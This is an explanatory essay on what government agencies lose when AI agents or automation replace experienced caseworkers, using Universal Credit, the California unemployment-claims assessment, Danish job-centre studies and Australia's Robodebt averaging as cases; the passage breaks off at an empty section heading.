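# Replacing experienced civil servants with AI agents and the loss of tacit institutional knowledge

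## Background: official knowledge, discretion and automation

Government agencies that pay benefits, assess taxes and issue permits decide huge numbers of cases. For most of their history they relied on caseworkers, the officials who gather the facts of a case and decide or recommend an outcome. Since the 1960s agencies have handed parts of that work to computers. AI agents are the newest candidates for it. They are language models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as databases, forms and email, with limited human direction.

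A British benefits case illustrates what can go wrong. In 2017 Danielle Johnson took a job as a school dinner lady at £472 a month and claimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates Universal Credit separately for each monthly assessment period. Because Johnson had applied on 31 August, hers ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When the month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, she was paid early, and two months' wages fell in the same assessment period. The facts come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020).

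The written rule and the data agreed. Regulation 54 bases earned income on "the actual amounts received in that period", and the payroll data that employers send to the tax authority correctly showed two payments. So the system counted £944 in one period and nothing in the next. Universal Credit falls by 63p for every pound earned above a "work allowance", which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2019) put at £192 a month at the time. With a maximum award of about £950, Johnson would normally have received about £774 a month. In a month with two payments she received about £476, and in the following month the full £950. The higher award did not make up for the lower one, because in the month without wages she had no earnings to set the allowance against. On these figures she lost 63% of £192, about £121, each time two payments fell in one period and none in the next.

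An experienced official who saw two identical monthly wages in one period, and none in the next, would probably have questioned them. But the official might not have been able to correct the result, because the regulations let the department set payroll data aside only if they were missing, late or wrong, and these data were right. The department argued that an automated calculation for millions of people needs clear inputs and cannot assess which month each wage belongs to. Hall explains in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages* that the Court of Appeal accepted the department's reading of regulation 54, which the High Court had rejected, but found it irrational to offer these claimants no other way of calculating their earnings. New rules followed in November 2020. According to Osborne, in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*, they let the department allocate a double payment to two periods where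 that gives a more accurate result.

Johnson's case is an exception case, one in which following the written procedure literally gives a result that experienced staff would recognise as wrong. Caseworkers catch only some of these cases. How much of the knowledge needed to catch them can an AI agent acquire, and who would notice the gaps once the staff who had it have left? What experienced staff "know" is also sometimes mistaken, prejudiced or unlawful, and the answer has to allow for that.

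### What cannot be said and what nobody wrote down

Discussions of tacit knowledge usually begin with Michael Polanyi's remark in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His favourite examples are skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, or while believing an entirely wrong explanation. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) extends the point to judgement. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but Polanyi thought the lists were useless until the students had learned to apply them at the bedside. How we recognise a face is also hard to put into words. British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was only one clue among others.

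Polanyi explained tacit knowledge by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People attend to a whole, such as a face or a disease, while relying on particulars that they do not attend to. If they switch their attention to the particulars, their performance fails, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. Analysis can recover some of the particulars, and Polanyi accepted that motion studies do this for physical skills. But he held that such analysis is always incomplete, because the learner still has to discover how to combine the particulars. Teaching works because an intelligent pupil works out what the job requires beyond what the teacher said. Readers of a procedures manual have to do much the same.

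Plenty of what an office has never written down would fit on a sheet of paper. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) studied Western physicists who could not reproduce Russian measurements, by then some twenty years old, of how slowly the ringing dies away in a sapphire crystal. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after a Russian colleague had come to work beside them. Collins distinguished several kinds of knowledge that pass between people in this way. One of them, "mismatched salience", is knowledge that goes unshared only because the expert does not realise that the newcomer needs telling and the newcomer does not know what to ask.

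Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge comes from sharing in the life of a group, and his example is a baker's sense of how much variation in a loaf is acceptable. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls the relational kind tacit "for no deep reason" and thinks that people can in principle spell out both it and the somatic kind, but he sees no foreseeable way of doing so for the collective kind. He adds that relational knowledge looks and feels just like the other kinds until somebody spells it out. An agency about to lose its staff therefore can't tell from outside which of its gaps an afternoon of interviews would close.

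Collins calls all three "tacit". For casework, it is clearer to reserve **tacit knowledge** for what people use in their work but cannot fully put into words. **Undocumented knowledge** is broader and covers everything staff know and use that is not in manuals, files or databases, whether or not it could be written down. For example, a caseworker might know that a certain employer always reports its payroll late. That knowledge is undocumented, but she could type it into a database today. Her sense that an applicant's story is inconsistent may be at least partly tacit.

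**Institutional knowledge** is what an organisation's staff know collectively, including its history, its workarounds and who knows what. It overlaps with the other two but is not the same as either. A clerk who doesn't know the answer to a question but knows which colleague to ask is using institutional knowledge. If that colleague leaves, the office is worse off, even though the clerk has forgotten nothing.

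### Discretion, from the counter to the code

Officials can act on what they know only where the rules give them discretion. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, found that the term has many facets across law and other disciplines. Here, discretion means the room a rule leaves an official to choose how to apply it to a case.

The classic account is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky's "street-level bureaucrats" are public workers, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. Legislators and senior managers set benefit levels and eligibility categories. But caseloads are too big for individual attention, so the workers develop routines and sort people into types to manage the workload. Lipsky argued that the workers make policy in the sense that the sum of their decisions is what the public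 receives.

In his account, workers at best invent fair ways of processing people in bulk, and at worst fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. His most extreme example is a prison guard who files a damaging report on an inmate for "silent insolence", meaning a dirty look. So the undocumented knowledge of an office includes shortcuts that staff devised to cope with overload, and these may not serve applicants.

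Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed this discretion in the Netherlands. In the old student grants department, officials knew most of the applicants, sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing, and contacted the dean about their progress. They estimated the incomes of small shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They also awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

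Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step then forced the department to standardise the one before it. A template for decision letters requires fixed categories of decision, those categories require a standard assessment, and that assessment determines in advance which facts are collected. By the early 1980s the officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a "screen-level" bureaucracy. When they wrote, it was being replaced by a "system-level" bureaucracy, in which applicants enter their own data and the remaining staff mostly maintain systems, link them or run help desks.

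Their second case, speeding fines, shows how a relevant fact can stop affecting a decision. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce the fine if a driver established that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system introduced in 1990, the law no longer allowed such reductions, and the collection agency had nobody equipped to make them.

The choices had moved to the designers, who must decide, once for everybody, what a vague term means and which databases to join. In the student grants system, the administrative court rejected the way the designers had translated the rules on travel expenses into code. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, similarly traces the double counting in Johnson's case to an arbitrary consequence of the design of the Universal Credit computer system.

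### Rule-based automation and AI agents

All of these systems are rule-based automation, which is software that applies fixed, pre-written rules to data. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts from averaged incomes, and MiDAS, the Michigan system that issued findings of unemployment fraud, are also rule-based. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such software "hand-coded" and puts it at one end of a five-part scale. "Agentic" systems, which work towards a goal through repeated rounds of reasoning and action, are at the other end.

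Rule-based software and an AI agent can handle Johnson's two wages differently. The software receives amounts and dates in fixed fields and adds up whatever falls inside the period. A letter from the school explaining the early payday cannot affect the result unless a designer has provided a field for it. An AI agent can read the letter. If the agency gives it the tools, it can also look up earlier payments, email the employer, draft a decision or pass the file to a person, choosing among these steps as it goes. It might recognise two ordinary monthly wages and stop, or it might apply regulation 54 literally, as the written procedure requires.

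In rule-based automation, a designer makes the unwritten choices before the first case arrives, perhaps without noticing, and the software then repeats them in every case. An auditor can in principle find these choices in the code, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be more than a person can follow. Even a readable rule can have unintended effects when applied to real data. They give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment and so also denies it to women on maternity leave.

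An agent makes many of the choices during the case, such as how much evidence is enough and whether to query an odd figure. No programmer wrote the answers down, and the agent's explanation may not match what produced the decision. In this respect an agent is closer to a caseworker than to Robodebt. It has to fill the gap Polanyi described between the instruction and the job, and it may do so well or badly. Lessons from the older failures therefore apply to agents only in part.

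The size of that gap depends on how much of the work the documents cover. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, consider public-sector tasks ideal for automation partly because they are "comprehensively documented". The Dutch history suggests some caution, because the grants office arrived at thoroughly documented procedures by reducing the job to what would fit on a form, which left out the phone calls to students and deans.

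### Four things called replacement

"Replacing" civil servants can mean at least four different things, and they do not have the same effect on what an office knows.

Removing a step takes one task away from an official who keeps the rest, as when the first Dutch computers took over printing decisions. Little knowledge is usually lost, unless the official was learning something from the step. For example, an officer who stops phoning students misses what they would have said.

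In 1986, the Dutch agency had no allocating officers. Form processors had replaced them, and the only street-level officials left were a few in the objections and appeals department.

An agency can reach the same headcount without dismissing anyone, by not refilling posts when people retire or resign. It may never decide that their knowledge is dispensable, but each person who leaves takes some of it with them, and there is no recruit to learn it from them first.

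Moving experienced staff into reviewing keeps them in the agency to check what the software proposes, but early evidence suggests this is not necessarily the safest course. Bovens and Zouridis cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that most errors arose where an expert system gave officials incomplete support, because the officials then relied on it too heavily. Reviewing can also turn into one of the other forms over time if the agency does not replace reviewers who retire.

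### The case for automation

The argument for automating starts with volume. Straub, Hashem and colleagues, in *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, estimate that UK central government handles about a billion transactions with citizens a year, of which some 143 million are complex and repetitive. They rate 84% of those as highly automatable, based on how routine the tasks are, not on trials. Saving one minute on each complex transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually. Passing a case through many officials also takes time, and a family behind on the rent needs a decision that is quick as well as correct. Automation can also make decisions more consistent. Bovens and Zouridis observe that software does not look out of the window to see who came by car, and the same study by Groothuis and Svensson found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems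 supported them fully. A rule that applies to everyone is also easier to challenge. Johnson and three other claimants took theirs to court, and the government changed it for everybody in their position. A student who lost part of her grant because of one official's private opinion that girls can sew might never have learned the reason, and a grants office is better off without that kind of official knowledge.

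## What experienced staff know that manuals and case files leave out

Suppose a machinist quits after her employer cuts her pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and then claims unemployment insurance. In the United States, states run this benefit for people who lose their work through no fault of their own, so a caseworker called an adjudicator has to decide whether the pay cut justified her leaving. The machinist is invented, but the obstacles her claim meets are real, though no single claim met all of them. Most come from California, where a strike team of outside experts led by Richardson and Pahlka spent six weeks in 2020 interviewing staff at the Employment Development Department and watching them work. *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka, 2020) reports what the team found. The pay cut and the rules for judging it come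 from Colorado. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes that state's guide for adjudicators.

### One claim from intake to feedback

The claim begins with a form and an identity check. California's staff have an 800-page training manual, and the department's computers compare the machinist's details with other agencies' records. If she gives a middle initial and her Social Security record has no middle name, the claim can drop out of automatic processing, and she then posts a copy of her driving licence. The identity office's scanner could not pick up red, the colour of the birth date and licence number on a California licence, so clerical staff wrote those details onto the copy by hand before scanning it. The strike team saw at least one number with a 1 and a 7 swapped. When a number fails to match, a worker who knows about the scanner will suspect a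 copying error, but others may suspect the machinist.

Her own answers can mislead too. Every two weeks she has to state whether any reason other than sickness or injury would have kept her from accepting full-time work. The department found in 2020 that many claimants had trouble with this question, and a mistaken "yes" could cost them the week's benefit or send the claim to staff for a telephone interview. Field staff repeatedly told the strike team that the forms confused people. Someone who has heard this from claimants will treat a surprising "yes" as a possible misreading and ask about it.

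Once the department accepts her identity, an adjudicator still can't decide the claim. The file contains her statement that she left over pay and her employer's reply that the cut was permanent and due to the budget. Colorado's guide lists the facts an adjudicator must establish for each kind of separation, and explains how to weigh conflicting accounts and when to request more information. But claimants often don't know which facts matter legally, and employers may characterise what happened without giving details. The adjudicator has to work out what is missing from this file, such as whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only hers and whether she objected before she left, and who could supply it. An adjudicator who doesn't ask these questions will either rely on the employer's one-line explanation or send out a general request for "further information" that brings back nothing useful.

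This kind of fact-finding, obtaining the missing or disputed facts that a decision legally depends on, takes up much of the job. Afane and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance in which adjudicators chose to seek more facts in 87% of claims. Knowing which document to request also helps. California's form for former federal employees asked for the three-digit code of their last duty station. Applicants found this hard to get right, and staff usually needed several phone calls to sort it out. The code is printed on the SF-8, a form every federal employee receives on leaving, so an official who knows this can ask for the form and read off the code.

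Suppose the adjudicator now knows that the cut was 29% and left the machinist $7 below the local range for her job, which is $32 to $38. Under Colorado's rules, she qualifies if the cut was "unreasonable" and she objected to it and did not accept the new terms. Under the guide, adjudicators consider whether the employer singled her out, the state of the economy, the employer's finances and whether similar workers accepted the cut. The guide also has a firmer rule that losing overtime or a shift premium is not unreasonable unless the employer had guaranteed it. But there is no formula for weighing a struggling employer's finances against a 29% cut. An adjudicator who has decided dozens of these claims can compare this one with the others and may remember which decisions failed on appeal. Two newcomers using the same guide could reasonably reach opposite decisions, and the machinist's income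 would then depend on which of them got her file. Experience makes decisions more consistent, though an office can also be consistently wrong.

If the adjudicator finds in her favour, somebody still has to process the payment in the computer system. In August 2020 California's system held 730,023 open work items entitled "Stop Payment Alert - Claim Review". Field staff explained to the strike team that these items don't stop payments. The system generates one automatically when somebody places a real alert on a claim, and the items had remained on an estimated hundreds of thousands of claims that no longer had an alert. A newcomer who took the title literally might withhold the machinist's payment.

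Saving the decision also took know-how. Changes made in the department's newer web system had to reach an older mainframe, and staff considered a wait of 10 to 20 minutes normal. They avoided touching the browser in the meantime. One manager recalled finishing a large batch of work, finding no trace of it on the mainframe and starting again, then discovering hours later that the first updates had gone through. The strike team saw delays of several minutes itself. It could not establish whether the worse problems staff described were current, long since fixed or never real, and staff may keep working around a fault for years after it has been fixed.

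A month later the machinist notices that her claim has the wrong start date. The department assigned each worker "skills" that determined which tasks the system would let them perform. Experienced staff often lacked permission to fix problems they understood, while others had permission but didn't know how. They passed such items to someone they knew or asked someone in another cubicle. In some offices this informal routing had grown into large spreadsheets that managers circulated among themselves. Staff could not return an item to the common pool, so a worker with nobody to ask was stuck. In 2020, some items from 2013 or earlier were still in individual queues, although a claim lasts only a year.

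Little of this reached the people in charge. The division that assigned the skills could not see the favours and spreadsheets, so it believed its division of labour was working as intended. One day a field office thought the mainframe was down, while the IT branch knew only of minor performance issues. Many staff had given up on the IT helpdesk because they expected it to waste their time. In the first half of 2020, the state's appeals board overturned 53% of the identity decisions that claimants appealed (9,519 of 18,111), yet Richardson and Pahlka had to recommend that the department monitor its appeals for signs of trouble. The better staff are at working around a bad procedure, the better it looks to managers, and a manager who automates the official version will leave out the workarounds it depended on.

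Managers who want to change a procedure also need to know why it exists. Some restrictions on staff were there to stop one person from both filing and paying a false claim, while others only divided the work into small pieces. They look the same to the worker at the screen, and only someone who knows their history can say which are safe to remove. California's main claims telephone line, for example, had been set up as a convenience number, not as a call centre. It rang the desk phones in one northern field office and could not be routed anywhere else. Staff there stopped answering it when they began working from home or moved to other duties. When the strike team visited the building and asked where the call centre was, an employee guessed that it might have moved to southern California.

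### Six kinds of knowledge

The machinist's claim called for six kinds of undocumented knowledge. Some of them would be much easier to write down than others.

| What staff know | Example from the claim | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts to seek | Whether the employer cut everyone's pay | In part: a guide can list the usual facts, but someone must spot the one missing here |
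| Which data to distrust | A licence number copied by hand | Yes, once somebody has noticed the fault |
| How vague terms are applied | When a pay cut is "unreasonable" | In part, through worked examples |
| Workarounds for faulty systems | Ignoring the "Stop Payment Alert" item | Yes, until the system changes |
| Whom to contact | The colleague who can correct a start date | Yes, until that colleague moves on |
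| The history behind a rule | Which restrictions guard against fraud | Yes, while somebody still remembers |

Only the first and third rows contain much strictly tacit knowledge. The others mostly list facts about a particular office. Even a very clever outsider couldn't work these out from the law, but a colleague could explain any one of them in a minute.

People often use a remark by a Californian claims processor to show how long it takes to learn all this. In July 2020 Marina Nitze, a colleague of Jennifer Pahlka's on the strike team, was working beside a group of processors. One kept answering her questions by saying he would have to check, because he was the new guy. When she eventually asked how long he had been there, he said 17 years, but that the people who really knew how to process claims had been there for 25 or more. Pahlka told this story in her book *Recoding America* (2023),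 where Afane and colleagues found it. She repeated it in an interview with Schechtman, *Schrödinger’s Government, black box*, and in written testimony to a United States Senate committee, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (Pahlka, 2024). All three accounts are Pahlka's, so the evidence is one man's modest description of himself, reported second hand.

It is also unclear what he was still learning. In the testimony, Pahlka blames the rules. Lawmakers and agencies have been adding to unemployment insurance since it began in 1935 and almost never remove anything, and California's regulations now come to nearly 10,000 pages. If the number of pages were the whole difficulty, software that can read them all ought to learn the job faster than any recruit, and shortening the rules would help everybody. Her book gives a second explanation, which The Connector quotes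 in its review, *Born Under Punchcards*. The 800-page manual does not equip anyone to do the job, because "much of the knowledge involves workarounds" that employees pass to each other and do not consistently write down. An AI agent could read the regulations on its first day, but it could not read workarounds that nobody had written down.

The anecdote doesn't show how the 17 years divide between the two, and it isn't evidence that a recruit needs that long to become useful. According to Richardson and Pahlka, a recruit took about six months to learn to process claims. In the unit that recalculates benefits, an entry-level technician needed three years of experience, schooling and formal tests to reach the next grade.

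### Why it stays unwritten

Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. An adjudicator may sense that a claimant's account is inconsistent before she can point to a contradiction, and a note that it "seemed wrong" wouldn't help the next person who reads the file. The medical students Polanyi describes had the same difficulty with lists of symptoms.

Staff also leave some things unrecorded because they seem too obvious to mention. The field staff who ignored the "Stop Payment Alert" items readily explained this to the strike team, but someone who has dismissed the same notice for years would hardly think of that as knowledge. This is the mismatched salience that Collins found among the physicists.

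Knowledge can also be spread across a group, so that no one person can write it all down. Over the years, California's staff had built dozens of macros, or shortcuts, on top of the mainframe, and they also had a web system, so they could do any given task in several ways. Richardson and Pahlka found that each worker had different habits, which made new recruits harder to train. An agency that interviewed only its best processor would learn only that person's habits. It would also miss the knowledge of who knows what, which staff use whenever they turn to a colleague for help.

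A written note can be out of date almost as soon as somebody files it. Any instruction to copy red print by hand would have become useless by September 2020, when the strike team reported that the scanner now captured red. An out-of-date note can be worse than none, because a conscientious reader, human or machine, will follow it. A short-lived fact is often easiest to keep in the memory of the person who uses it, who will usually notice when it stops being true.

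Finally, staff may leave something out because writing it down could be awkward for them, legally or personally. A shortcut may break a rule, or a frank description of a claimant may hurt her if she reads it. In these cases, unlike the others, staff know exactly what they are leaving out.

### Labels that caseworkers keep out of the file

The best-documented case is a job centre in Denmark's capital region. For *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) spent four weeks there, spread over seven months in 2018 and 2019. They observed and interviewed seven caseworkers, usually watching each for a day and returning the next day for more observation and an interview of about an hour. The municipality wanted to use AI to predict who would stay unemployed for a long time, and computer scientists on the same research project were already experimenting with the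 municipality's anonymised case data.

Danish law gave these caseworkers two categories. Match group 2.2 was for people who could take a full-time job within three months, and match group 2.3 was for people who had problems beyond unemployment. Placing someone in 2.3 required documents such as medical records, which could arrive late, contain too little information or never arrive. One caseworker was responsible for a man in group 2.2 who had not worked for eight years. The caseworker was sure something was wrong and that the centre lacked the right information, but could not move him to 2.3 without the documents.

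So the staff made up finer categories. A "heavy" 2.2 was someone officially ready for work but whom staff didn't expect to find any soon. A "light" one might manage with some support. There were "good" and "best" people in each group, and "coming 2.3's", who were waiting for their documents. These labels affected what people received. A caseworker who ran a course in job skills invited only the "best 2.3's", and the centre took the labels into account when it distributed cases. When a case changed hands, staff usually passed on the label by word of mouth. If the previous caseworker had left, the new one could look up a list of everyone who had handled the case before, but this was useful only while somebody on the list still worked there.

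The caseworkers could have typed "heavy" into the system, but they gave Petersen and colleagues several reasons for not doing so. Claimants have a right to read their files and would not like to see themselves described as heavy. Outsiders would misunderstand words that made sense only to people who used them every day. A written label might also stick to someone who had since changed. One caseworker had taken over a man whom a colleague called aggressive, and found that he wasn't. Because the description had only ever been spoken, it was easy to drop. The caseworkers were also sceptical of predicting people's futures, and it suited them that the AI would lack the information to do it.

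Caseworkers sometimes used more discretion than the law allowed. A woman whom the researchers call Lene was in group 2.2, so she had to apply for at least two jobs a week. Her caseworker thought that merely getting up in the morning was a challenge for her, and asked for two applications over the next two weeks instead. The caseworker told the researchers that the law did not permit this, but saw nothing to gain from reporting Lene to the team that stops people's payments, and thought that doing so might break her. This may have been the wisest way to handle Lene, but it meant that an official quietly suspended a legal duty for one person. An equally fragile woman with a stricter caseworker could have lost her payments, and nobody comparing the two files could tell why.

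These gaps in the records also caused problems for the computer scientists. Their early models relied on the history of each person's match groups, so the computer scientists needed to know why people had moved between groups or left them. The reasons most often recorded were "other" and "change to other match group". They could not even tell reliably whether a case had ended with the person getting a job.

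Seven caseworkers in one office are a small sample. All knew that AI was coming and that the fieldwork would inform its design, which may have made them keener to stress what a computer could not capture. Petersen and colleagues established that the unwritten labels existed and that staff acted on them, but did not test whether the "heavy" claimants were in fact further from finding work.

### What caseworkers lose on the telephone

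A second Danish study followed caseworkers who had lost one of their sources of information. When the pandemic closed the job centres in the spring of 2020, staff who had always met claimants in person had to assess them by telephone. For *The Role of Physical Cues in Co-located and Remote Casework*, Flügge and Møller (2023) interviewed six caseworkers at three job centres by telephone every week for ten weeks, 60 interviews in all. Later, when some meetings had resumed in person, they held 18 more interviews with five of the six and spent 22.5 hours observing at two of the centres.

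In person, the caseworkers had noticed many things that no procedure mentioned. Dirty clothes or a smell of alcohol early in the morning suggested problems that a claimant had not brought up. Claimants who misunderstand their obligations may lose benefits, so if someone said she understood hers but looked confused, the caseworker could explain them again. Over the telephone, caseworkers could not notice these signs. It was also harder to compare impressions with colleagues, who were now at home as well. The caseworkers relied more on what earlier colleagues had written in the file, although they were now less able to see what it had missed.

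Some claimants may have been better off dealing with caseworkers by telephone. Flügge and Møller point out that people on the telephone had more control over what they disclosed, and that judging someone by appearance can lead to prejudice. Dirty clothes can mean that someone is struggling to cope, or that they cycled in the rain. The study draws on caseworkers' accounts and observation of their work, and it did not measure whether their telephone assessments were less accurate. It is therefore good evidence that caseworkers use physical cues, but no evidence that the cues improve their decisions.

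An AI agent that works from files and messages would be in much the same position as those caseworkers in the spring of 2020. It would depend on notes by people who had met the claimant, and nobody would write new notes of that kind if staff stopped meeting claimants.

### One hundred identical files

A developer might train a model to reproduce staff decisions from 100 case files that each contain the entry "missed two appointments" and are otherwise identical. Staff excused 60 of these claimants and sanctioned 40. They had reasons, such as a hospital stay in one case and a string of ignored phone calls in another, but they recorded none of them.

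The model receives the same input 100 times, so it cannot tell one claimant from another. Its decisions differ from the staff's in 40 cases if it excuses everybody and in 60 if it sanctions everybody. If it sanctions a random share *p* of the claimants, it wrongly sanctions about 60*p* of those whom the staff excused and wrongly excuses about 40(1 − *p*) of those whom they sanctioned, for a total of 40 + 20*p* errors. That total is smallest when *p* is zero, so the best possible rule is to excuse everybody, which gets 40 of the 100 cases wrong.

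Suppose the agency won't accept a model that never sanctions anyone, and adjusts it to sanction 40% of claimants at random, the same rate as the staff. The expected number of errors rises to 48. A manager who compared only the overall rates would see no change from past practice, even though nearly half of the individual decisions were different.

More files of the same kind do not lower the error rate. With 10,000 files, the best rule still makes 4,000 errors. The extra files let the model estimate more precisely that staff excuse 60% of such claimants, but they don't show which 60%. A larger or more capable model can't do better, because the files lack the information it would need. Statisticians call this limit the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve with the information provided.

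Recording one more fact can greatly reduce the minimum number of errors. Suppose staff had noted who rang in advance to say they couldn't come, and that 50 of the excused claimants had done so but only 5 of the sanctioned ones. A rule that excuses the callers and sanctions everyone else would get 15 cases wrong instead of 40. Real files also vary more than these, and other entries may partly reveal the missing reason. Petersen and colleagues considered whether years out of work could be used as a proxy for the label "heavy". They could not say whether caseworkers saw everyone with a long gap as "heavy", and a model built on that assumption would treat all of those people as hopeless cases.

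"Wrong" here means only that the model disagrees with the staff. Caseworkers may have imposed some of the 40 sanctions because they disliked a claimant's manner, and a model that matched the staff perfectly would repeat them. When the file gives no reasons, a reviewer can't tell those sanctions from the justified ones, and neither can the developer choosing which decisions to train the model on.

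Unlike a model trained on old files, an agent could contact the claimant and ask why she missed the appointments. But it would first have to identify her reason as important, and nothing in the 100 files indicates that staff ever asked.

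## Robodebt: income averaging without the officer's checks

Until 2015, if someone's tax and benefit records disagreed, an Australian compliance officer contacted them to find out why. The Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefits service, then replaced most of these checks with a largely automated process that became known as Robodebt. The process estimated people's fortnightly earnings from yearly totals, and the department demanded money back from anyone who seemed to have earned too much for the benefits they had received.

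The fullest account is the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that heard 115 witnesses. *Report* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) reprints the Commission's overview, and *Summary of the report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) condenses the chapters.

### How an officer handled a mismatch

Australian employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole financial year. People on benefits declared their earnings to Human Services every fortnight, because the law based each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income. The department had compared the two sets of records for years. A mismatch might mean someone had under-declared their wages, or only that their pay periods didn't line up with the department's fortnights.

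Before 2015 the department followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing the largest ones and those most likely to involve an overpayment. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, an officer first read the file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. Any debt came only after these steps.

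Officers themselves seldom used averaging, which divides a wage total evenly among the fortnights it covers. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that suggested regular pay. The Commission considered this use legitimate. The calculation was reliable because officers had gathered the facts first.

### What the department removed

Robodebt began with the tax figure and left the recipient to disprove it. The system sent her the total and dates her employer had given, and told her to go online and explain the difference between that total and the income she had reported. If she didn't reply, or didn't provide details that the system accepted, it averaged the total over the whole period between those dates. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit she had received. The same could happen if she confirmed online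 that the total was correct, because the department did not warn her that the system would then average it.

The department no longer asked the employer for details before it raised a debt. Recipients had to get them instead, though they couldn't compel employers to provide them and might have to account for wages from five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, others were unhelpful, and some people didn't want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The department also made it harder to get help from an officer by deliberately leaving the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

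With fewer checks, the department could process far more cases. Officers had reviewed 20,000 files a year, and at that rate the department's first target of 866,857 mismatches from three financial years would have taken 43 years. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 letters a week. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews in the first online phase, 681,292 in the second and 247,459 in the third, or about 1.15 million in total.

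It was reasonable to look at more cases. Officers had left most mismatches alone, so of two people who had under-declared their wages, the department might pursue one and never contact the other. But the department assumed that each of the hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant a debt. The Commission thought officers had probably already found most of the money, because they had started with the most promising files.

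### The arithmetic of a false debt

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 in a fortnight. These rates are invented to keep the sums simple. She earned nothing while she was on the benefit and correctly declared no income, so she was entitled to all $6,500 and owes nothing.

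Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaging then goes as follows:

- Averaged income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: 50% × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight
- False debt: 13 × $450 = $5,850

The department would ask her to repay nine-tenths of her benefit. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring her bill to $6,435. Averaging understates her wages by $1,000 a fortnight in the first half of the year, as much as it overstates them in the second. But she claimed no benefit in the first half, so the understatement doesn't reduce her debt. The two errors in Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit didn't cancel out for a similar reason.

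The false debt would not have arisen if the employer had reported that the job ended in December. The system would have divided $26,000 by 13, assigned $2,000 to each fortnight she worked and assigned nothing to the fortnights on benefit. But employers didn't have to report dates more precise than the financial year. An officer who saw that she began claiming halfway through the year would probably have suspected that her wages stopped then and asked for her last payslip.

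Averaging gives the right answer when pay is steady. If the worker had instead earned $400 every fortnight, drawn the benefit all year and declared no wages, she would owe 26 × $150 = $3,900, and averaging would give the same figure. But people on benefits often have irregular earnings. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission pointed out in The Conversation that the method works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

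Human Services had evidence of this before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department notes that Human Services' own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually. Even a difference of a few dollars would count towards that figure, so it doesn't show how large the errors were or how often they went against the recipient. Once the scheme was running, Human Services reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. But averaging had produced many of those debts, so this figure couldn't show how many people really owed money.

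### Facts that never reached the calculation

The new system lacked some of the information that officers used to find out, such as the date when a job ended. It could also count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name in the two sets of records. An officer who saw identical earnings under a company's legal name and its shop name would probably have guessed that they came from one job.

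The system also averaged people's earnings when they didn't reply, whatever the reason. Human Services wrote to the addresses it had on file, although some people had left benefits years before and moved house. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 recipients, about 60% did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. Under the old process, an officer who got no answer could still ask the employer. By 27 January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the first online phase.

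Records could lack facts that the department had once known. Human Services used "vulnerability indicators" on people's records to identify those who might need help from staff. In September 2015 it learned that one man had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. The Commission found that his record should have carried an indicator. He later died by suicide, and his family identified the scheme as a factor.

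Very little of this was tacit knowledge, since dates, payslips and health warnings can all be recorded on a form. The officers knew that a yearly total was not enough to establish a debt, and they had the authority to obtain the other information they needed. Choosing which mismatches to pursue may have required judgement that was harder to write down.

### Warnings that managers overruled

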